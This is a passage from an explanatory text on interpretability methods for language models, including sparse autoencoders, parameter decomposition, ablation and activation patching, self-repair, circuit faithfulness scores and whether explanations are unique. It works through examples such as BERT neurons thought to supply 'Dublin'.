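The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. With this term alone, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could copy x perfectly using meaningless features. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

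The two-neuron layer shows why this can work. Describing rain, (−0.5, 0.87), along the axes of the two neurons adds 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 to the second term, while describing it with one feature that points in its own direction adds 1. The penalty therefore favours the true direction. But it can also produce a false feature. When Ireland and rain occur together, describing them with a separate feature for each adds 2, while one merged feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) adds only 1. If texts about Ireland usually mention rain, the autoencoder may therefore learn "rainy Ireland" as one feature even though the network represents the two separately.

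Transcoders apply the same idea to a step of computation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse list of features, so its features are candidate descriptions of what the MLP does as well as what its activations contain. However, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a transcoder has a different functional form from the MLP it approximates. It is hard to tell which of the model's weights a feature corresponds to, or whether the transcoder will still match the MLP on a different kind of text.

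Both methods leave a remainder, x − x̂, which is the part of the activations that the features don't account for. When researchers build a circuit from autoencoder features, they usually add this remainder back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes computing the remainder on the original input and holding it fixed while changing the features. The model with the autoencoder inserted then gives exactly the same outputs as the original model until a feature is changed, so researchers can test features one at a time. But the remainder may carry part of the answer, so a claim that certain features are the complete mechanism needs another test in which researchers also ablate the remainder.

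The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal to the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

A small remainder wouldn't prove that the features are right either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, using some directions much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features, all accounted for 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered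 only 7% to 9%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common directions. An investigator looking for a rare fact, such as the capital of a small country, should expect such a method to miss the feature for it.

### What an untrained network looks like

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether people can make sense of its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and random networks.

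The scores came from 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages also activated it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores stayed near 0.5 only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The smallest random models scored lower than their trained counterparts, so the test could distinguish some random networks from trained ones.

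The random networks' features were mostly simple. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". A word enters the network as the same vector each time, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve this structure or even make it sparser. When they passed artificial data with three features in two dimensions through a small random network, the three features were still visible in its output. Features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained models. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that average interpretability scores can't establish whether autoencoders find anything that training produced.

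This matters for selective realism because a random network has no predictive success that its features could be responsible for. An investigator who finds an interpretable feature should run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and see whether a similar feature appears. The copy would probably have a feature that responds to the word "Ireland", but probably not one that responds to descriptions of Ireland that never name the country. The second feature would therefore be a better candidate for something the network learned.

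Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B in their main experiment, and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
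| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Close" overstates it, though, because the rule allowed each direction to move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. So the result is better evidence against the tests than against the features. High scores on all four tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

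### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team works at Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The first piece outputs u₁, scaled by how strongly the incoming vector points along r₁. The other pieces do the same with their own directions, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

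Many different sets of pieces add up to W, so the method has to choose one. For each input, an auxiliary network assigns every piece an importance between 0 and 1. Training keeps the total importance low, so each input needs few pieces. It also requires that removing the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output much. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a method from 2025, tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that change the output most. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the unimportant pieces at once could wrongly discard the pair. Removing only one would change the output and reveal the mistake.

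Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 pieces that were ever important, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, which was the original model's error after about 12% of its training. After 20 steps, the search for damaging combinations found removals that changed the outputs moderately, but after 160 steps the outputs bore almost no relation to the original ones. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but a piece that counts as unimportant under mild tests may matter under harder ones.

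The remaining option is to train a model whose parts are easier to separate. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections to trace. This is the most demanding method here, because the investigator must be free to replace the model. The restriction also makes the model somewhat less capable. Finding a clean circuit in a sparse model would not show how BERT produces "Dublin", since two networks can give the same answers by different means.

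### Ranking the candidates

Whatever the unit, a network contains too many to ablate one by one. Researchers therefore estimate each component's effect first. Let m be the margin, a the component's activation on the current input, and a₀ the value that would replace it, such as zero. The usual estimate is

score = (a − a₀) · ∂m/∂a

where ∂m/∂a, the gradient, is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes. If a₀ is zero, the score is simply the activation times the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components at once, while exact ablation needs a separate run for each.

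The estimate assumes that the margin changes along a straight line, which can hide components that matter only jointly, such as two attention heads that each carry the answer "Mary". Suppose that two such components have activations a = 1 and b = 1, and that the margin is

m = a + b − ab

The margin is 1. Removing either component alone leaves it at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0, and the gradient for b is also 0. Both components therefore score zero, although together they produce the whole answer.

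Researchers can improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several steps between a₀ and a, a method called integrated gradients. In this example, it helps only if both components change together. As both rise from 0 to 1, the gradient for each falls from 1 to 0, so each gets an average score of 0.5. If only a changes while b stays at 1, a's score is still zero. Dai and colleagues raised the activations of BERT's neurons one at a time, so two neurons that could each supply "Dublin" alone might both have scored near zero and been left off their list.

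Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits in five Pythia models. They note that a single connection can look unnecessary because the computation reroutes through others. Small differences between inputs can then decide which connections a search keeps, so the paper recommends keeping those that most runs select.

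Exact measurements don't always rank components better than estimates do. Mueller and colleagues tried both on the Mary and John task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Circuits chosen by exact patching of single connections had an average gap of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for circuits chosen by estimates from an integrated-gradients method. They suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it tests each connection alone and is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. A method that chose many connections at once reached 0.03, which was better than exact patching but no better than integrated gradients.

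### How the units compare

Mueller and colleagues compared several units on the RAVEL benchmark, which measures whether editing a model's activations can change a single attribute of a city. For example, changing the country of Paris should change the model's answer about its country but not its answer about its language. Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reported results from an open competition on the same benchmark. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched the expected ones, averaged over layers.

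| Unit | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Single entries of the activation vector | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Nonlinear features (2025 competition) | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Autoencoder features did slightly worse than the plain entries of the activation vector. Similarly, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons gave circuits about as small as autoencoder features did. Researchers therefore have little reason to trust an autoencoder feature more than a neuron just because a more elaborate method produced it.

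DAS constructs its directions to pass this kind of test, while an autoencoder learns its features without information about the variable, which gives DAS an advantage that the table doesn't show. The nonlinear features also need caution because, as Arad and colleagues warn, such flexible methods can potentially find any variable, including ones that the model doesn't have. This is the carry problem again, now in a method that intervenes, since the added function may perform the computation that the investigator attributes to the model.

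This comparison did not include parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues compared with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs in their small model. With standard training, parameter decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same goal, although parameter decomposition performed better when the test differed from the training goal. The evidence so far comes from one small model, so it is too early to prefer parameter decomposition for a model the size of Llama.

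Neurons are still a sensible place to start when testing the Dublin claim, provided that the investigator also tests groups of them and uses different sentences for selection and evaluation. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the circuits on 40 other pairs. Someone studying BERT could likewise rank neurons on some wordings of the question about Ireland's capital and use the remaining wordings for the ablation tests.

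## Testing a component by removing or replacing its activity

An investigator can test candidate components by changing each one's activation and observing the output, using sentences that played no part in choosing the components. The investigator should make most decisions about the test before the first run, because someone who makes them afterwards can often find a combination that makes a favoured component look important.

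The investigator first chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it. For the Dublin claim, the behaviour might be that BERT completes "The capital of Ireland is __" with "Dublin" rather than "London", and the measure would be the margin between those two scores. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this margin to the probability of the right answer. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each tends to shift the margin by a fairly steady amount, while its effect on the probability depends on how high the probability already was. If only two answers are possible, adding 2 to the margin can raise the probability of the right one from 50% to 88%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The margin can also grow just because the wrong answer's score fell, so it helps to look at both scores.

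The next choice is the value that replaces the component's activation. Each option asks a different question:

| Intervention | Replacement value | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the answer change if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a reference set of inputs | Does the answer depend on how the activation differs from that average? |
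| Resampling | Its value on another input from a set | Does the answer depend on what differs between inputs in the set? |
| Patching from a chosen input | Its value on one particular input | Does the answer depend on what differs between these two inputs? |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists two further options, adding random noise to the input and using whichever constant harms the model least.

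Activation patching is the most specific of these methods. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using it to find where a model handles landmarks. The investigator runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the model's scores shift from Rome towards Paris. Using a saved activation from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead find components that depend on the language.

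The investigator then repeats the intervention on random components, matched in number and layer. This comparison is biased toward a group picked for its large effect, because some of that effect may be luck on the sentences used to pick it. Testing on unused sentences reduces the problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes another remedy, repeating the whole selection procedure after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples. This compares the real group with groups that had the same chance to benefit from luck.

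Finally, the investigator reports how much the effect varies across inputs. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the tested questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A "clean" input produces the behaviour being studied, and a "corrupted" input is a similar one that doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the component's normal activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

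The two tests can disagree. Suppose that an answer depends on components A and B:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either is enough | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

Two attention heads that can each supply "Mary" fit the lower row, so denoising would find them but noising one at a time would not.

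Denoising can also make a late component seem responsible for work done by earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Although the head is part of the mechanism, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back "Prize", because the saved activation already reflects what the head did.

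For the Dublin claim, noising could mean copying the two neurons' activations from "The capital of France is __" into the sentence about Ireland. If the neurons store the fact, the margin for "Dublin" should fall. Denoising would mean copying their activations from the sentence about Ireland into the one about France and checking whether "Dublin" becomes more likely relative to "Paris". Dai and colleagues' results suggest that noising would have an effect, because the neurons for a fact were far more active on sentences that expressed it than on others.

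### Twelve neurons the answer needs

Yavuz's experiment on capitals shows why the replacement value matters. Each question offered two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers of Qwen3-0.6B, one at a time, and kept the six with the largest effects. Yavuz then added six more from a gradient ranking, so that neurons with weak individual effects could also be included.

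Zeroing all twelve neurons cut the margin by 27% (95% interval 26% to 30%), while zeroing random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The effects were almost perfectly additive. Summing the effects of individual neurons accounted for 99% of the variation between subsets, and no pair had a noticeable effect beyond the sum of its two neurons' effects. The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings.

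These results are weaker evidence for a mechanism that stores capitals than they appear. As described earlier, replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions left the margin almost unchanged, whether or not the correct letter was the same. Replacing them with their averages over other capital questions had no noticeable effect either.

The results are consistent because zeroing and resampling test different things. The neurons' activations hardly vary between capitals, so setting a typical activation to zero changed it about twenty times as much as its usual variation. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this because it tested only whether the selected group mattered more than others.

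### From Scar to Simba

In a second study, Yavuz used questions for which a wrong answer would be informative. One asked, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it takes two steps: identifying Simba, then Scar. Yavuz wrote twenty such questions for three small models from different families. The models could answer nearly all the individual steps but only about half of the combined questions, which left ten or eleven questions per model.

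For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and saved their activations while the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Copying these activations into the run on the full question often made the model answer "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model now prefers the first-step answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
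| Written answer begins with it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Same result with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that change "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where subsets with no shared neuron each change the preference | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Patching both lowered the right answer's score by a median of 3.7 and raised the first-step answer's score by 4.1. Zeroing a separately chosen group lowered the right answer's score by 5.4 but raised the first-step answer's score by only 2.7.

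Some of the patching effect came from damage, though. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed a median of 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model, although results varied widely. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer. The neurons did mainly affect the original question. Patching them on other questions, with activations from those questions' first steps, shifted the margin by 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on the original question.

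Although patching four of the twelve neurons is enough to change the answer, the other eight may also contribute. Yavuz found that effects grew smoothly as the patch included more neurons. Suppose that patching each of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, patching any four neurons changes the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets that can each do it. If the margin starts at 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Non-overlapping sets can therefore each change the answer by contributing to the same total, without being separate mechanisms.

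Yavuz's data fit this explanation. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, so the pattern is tentative and needs testing on new data.

The study has other limits, most of which Yavuz reports. The models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the interventions covered only the last position in the prompt. Each question had only one random control group, and finding no changes in eleven questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%. Yavuz checked the margin for the separate subsets but not the written answers. The four-neuron subsets whose written answers Yavuz did check, on the Lion King question in Qwen, all shared the same two neurons. Yavuz revised several definitions between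 pilot runs and lists the changes. The study did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so it neither confirms nor refutes that demonstration.

### When zero is an unusual value

A component can look important because zeroing it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and later components use the difference. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2.5. Zero is five times as far below the midpoint as the value for false statements, so zeroing the neuron sends a greatly exaggerated "false" signal.

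*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places every replacement value on such a scale. Setting a neuron to its average removes the true/false signal on average, but not for each pair of statements. With resampling, the dose depends on the other input. Investigators usually choose a method without knowing the dose.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task with Mary and John, known as indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. They avoided setting activations to zero for a related reason. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing gave noisy results. Instead, they replaced activations with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information that the next word should be a name but removed the information about which name.

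The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every example sum is one too high, so that the model learns to add an extra one. It reports that ablating a group of attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every test question, whether the ablation used zeros, mean values or values specific to each question. This agreement makes it much less likely that an unusual activation caused the effect.

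### When other components hide the loss

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. If a component contributes 4 to the margin and a backup restores 3 once that component is removed, the margin falls by only 1.

Wang and colleagues found this kind of self-repair while tracing the indirect-object circuit, which contains 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. But ablating all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had taken over much of the copying.

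Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so the network learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout isn't required. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, and ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the answer.

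McGrath and colleagues also compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much its output directly raised the answer's score, and how much the score fell after they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers the second was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also affects later layers. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, self-repair in this study made up for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. The remaining 30% is usually still visible, so self-repair doesn't make ablation useless.

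A backup that switches on is only one possible explanation. Another is a counterweight, which already opposes the component in the intact network and stops when the component is gone. Both can produce the same measured loss:

| | Component | Second component before ablation | Second component after | Everything else | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
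| Counterweight | 4 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Removing only the second component would distinguish the two possibilities. The margin would stay at 5 if the component were a backup and rise to 8 if it were a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights explain self-repair. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin. They changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much other components contributed at each step. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Their contributions changed roughly linearly, and the fitted lines predicted held-out steps reasonably well. A backup that stayed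 idle until the signal was lost would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

This is good evidence that many components oppose others before any ablation, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The main experiment covers one task, and the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights.

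*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, backup heads contributed more and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. The paper also measures this kind of repair in other models, but its experiments removed unequal contributions from them, so they don't show which models repair themselves most.

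Researchers can also search for backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the three name movers from GPT-2 small, then ranks the other 141 heads by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen head not on the list 94% of the time. With ordinary one-at-a-time ablation, the figure was 60%, where chance is 50%.

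### Finding and scoring a circuit

Testing components one at a time doesn't show whether a set of them can produce the behaviour together. To test that, researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how well the remainder reproduces the behaviour.

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so in 2023 Conmy and colleagues introduced an automated search called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation with the one from a corrupted input. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

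Pruning can miss redundant components. If two heads can each supply "Mary", ACDC deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, because the answer now depends on it. The resulting circuit gives the right answer but leaves out a head that the full model uses.

Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness. Arora and colleagues use the formula

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated baseline) / (full model − ablated baseline)

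where each term is an average margin and the baseline is the margin with every component ablated. If the circuit has a margin of 4, the baseline 1 and the full model 5, the faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. The circuit recovers three quarters of the margin that the components add to the baseline.

Wang and colleagues divided their circuit's average margin by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline. The margins were 3.10 and 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. By their method, the circuit in the example would score 4/5, or 0.80.

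A circuit can score highly even if it is missing components, so Arora and colleagues also measure completeness. They ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact, which should reduce the margin to the baseline if the circuit is complete. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the margins. The margins were similar when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found one that made the margins differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original margin. The circuit performed most of the task but omitted some components the model could use for it.

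Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. A score above 1 can occur when a circuit omits components that lower the margin. If the circuit with a margin of 4 lost a component that subtracts 3, its margin would rise to 7 and its faithfulness to 1.5, even though it would resemble the model less.

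### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable variations in method. Ablating individual connections gave higher faithfulness scores than ablating whole heads, and replacing activity with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing it with averages. Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit left out. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

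The score even depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after calculating percentages. If the full model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1, averaging the margins first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real circuit, where some individual sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average therefore hid many sentences on which the circuit did not match the model.

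Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, as it did with Yavuz's capital neurons. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer whose weights came from a known program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. When they used the definition of the correct circuit that matched the ablation method, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

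So which circuit is correct may depend on what we count as part of the task. For indirect objects, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects the name.

Other differences are harder to justify. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the connections that ACDC had selected with keeping every outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. The looser test counts connections that the search had rejected as part of the circuit, and it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

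Training a model to have simpler circuits doesn't remove the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports better faithfulness for circuits with very small parts, but says they are "by no means maximally faithful". The paper validates its circuits with mean ablation. Early results were much worse on part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

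### Formal tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
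- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They tested six circuits. Two came from models with hand-written programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four continue a repeated sequence ("induction"), fill in a variable name in Python documentation ("docstring"), identify an indirect object, and complete a range of years with a later year ("greater-than").

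| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, are also the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's without much effect on faithfulness.

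Despite these failures, the researchers had found important parts of the network, though not a complete and minimal account of the behaviour. The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail as clearly as one that scored far below it. In an easier comparison, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

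Shi and colleagues also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a similar sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Mixing activations from two sentences may disrupt the model more than using a consistent set from the wrong sentence, so a large drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the circuit contains everything important.

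### What a clean result supports

Suppose the two Dublin neurons do well on every test in this section. Replacing their activations with those from the French sentence lowers the margin for "Dublin", and copying their activations from the Irish sentence into the French one raises it. Random neurons have no such effect, other replacement values give similar results, and all of this holds on wordings not used before. The investigator could then say that these neurons contribute to the answer, and by how much, in this copy of BERT on sentences like these. The investigator would also have ruled out that the neurons give the same signal for every country, which is the explanation that fits Yavuz's capital neurons.

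*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding from such a result that the neurons are *the* mechanism. A patch that changes the answer shows that intervening on those neurons is enough to change it. It doesn't show that the model would have failed without them, or that no other neurons could have the same effect. Running both noising and denoising partly addresses this, but a noising result still depends on the replacement value and on how the other components respond.

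These tests also don't establish what the neurons represent. The neurons could store the link between Ireland and Dublin, or they could respond to Ireland and pass that information to other neurons that supply the capital. In either case, copying activations between the two sentences would change the answer. An investigator could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the country the same and changing the question, for example by asking for Ireland's currency. Neurons that only signal "Ireland" should be about as active as before, while neurons specific to its capital should be much less active.

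## Checking whether the explanation found is the only one that fits

Two different explanations of the same network can both pass every ablation and patching test. Showing that two neurons in BERT supply "Dublin" doesn't show that the tests would reject another pair of neurons, or another account of what these two do. This problem can arise even when no other network has an equal score, because both explanations are of one network.

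Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of networks. There, an explanation consists of an algorithm and the location in the network where each step happens. It is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. Two explanations conflict if they give different algorithms or place the same one in different parts of the network.

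### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

Researchers search for explanations in two ways. In a circuit-first search, they look for a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its components do. They usually judge the circuit by its faithfulness to the full model. Dai and colleagues roughly followed this approach when they found neurons that affected the model's prediction of "Dublin" and then described them as storing a fact.

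In an algorithm-first search, researchers write down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and then look for parts of the network that behave like its variables, as in the search for a carry in a model that adds numbers. The measure is causal alignment, a match between the algorithm's steps and parts of the network, which researchers test by making the same change to both.

A circuit-first search can stop too early, at the first interpretation that fits. An algorithm-first search can find only algorithms that someone has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which ones to try.

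### An interchange intervention by hand

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how causal alignment works. Its task is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network computes

neuron 1 = A + B

neuron 2 = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
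| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an investigator proposes that the network works out whether *either* input is 1 and whether *both* are, and answers 1 if only the first is true. Neuron 1 would then hold "either" (true if its value is at least 1), and neuron 2 would hold "both".

The investigator tests the claim about neuron 2 with a swap called an interchange intervention. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, called the source, and record that neuron 2 is 1. They then run it on 1 and 0, called the base, but set neuron 2 to the recorded value. Neuron 1 is still 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The investigator makes the same swap in the algorithm. "Either" is true for the base, and "both" is now true because its value comes from the source, so the algorithm also answers 0.

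Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm still agree after the swap. The four possible inputs make 16 pairs, and the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 whichever neuron the investigator swaps, so the accuracy is 100%.

A rival algorithm stores input A and then checks whether B differs from it. It also computes XOR correctly for every input, so no test of the network's answers can rule it out. To test the claim that neuron 1 holds A, we can copy the neuron's value from one run into another. The algorithm and the network then agree on only 9 of the 16 pairs of runs. For example, copying neuron 1 from a run on 0 and 1 into a run on 0 and 0 changes the network's output to 1, but the algorithm still answers 0 because A was 0 in both runs. These interchange interventions can therefore rule out a claim about the network's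 mechanism even when the algorithm predicts every output correctly.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues examined how many explanations pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could list every circuit in it and run each one with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret every neuron in the successful circuits as a logic gate, such as "either" or "both".

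| What they counted | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that computed XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Combinations of circuit and interpretation | 45,543 |
| Perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

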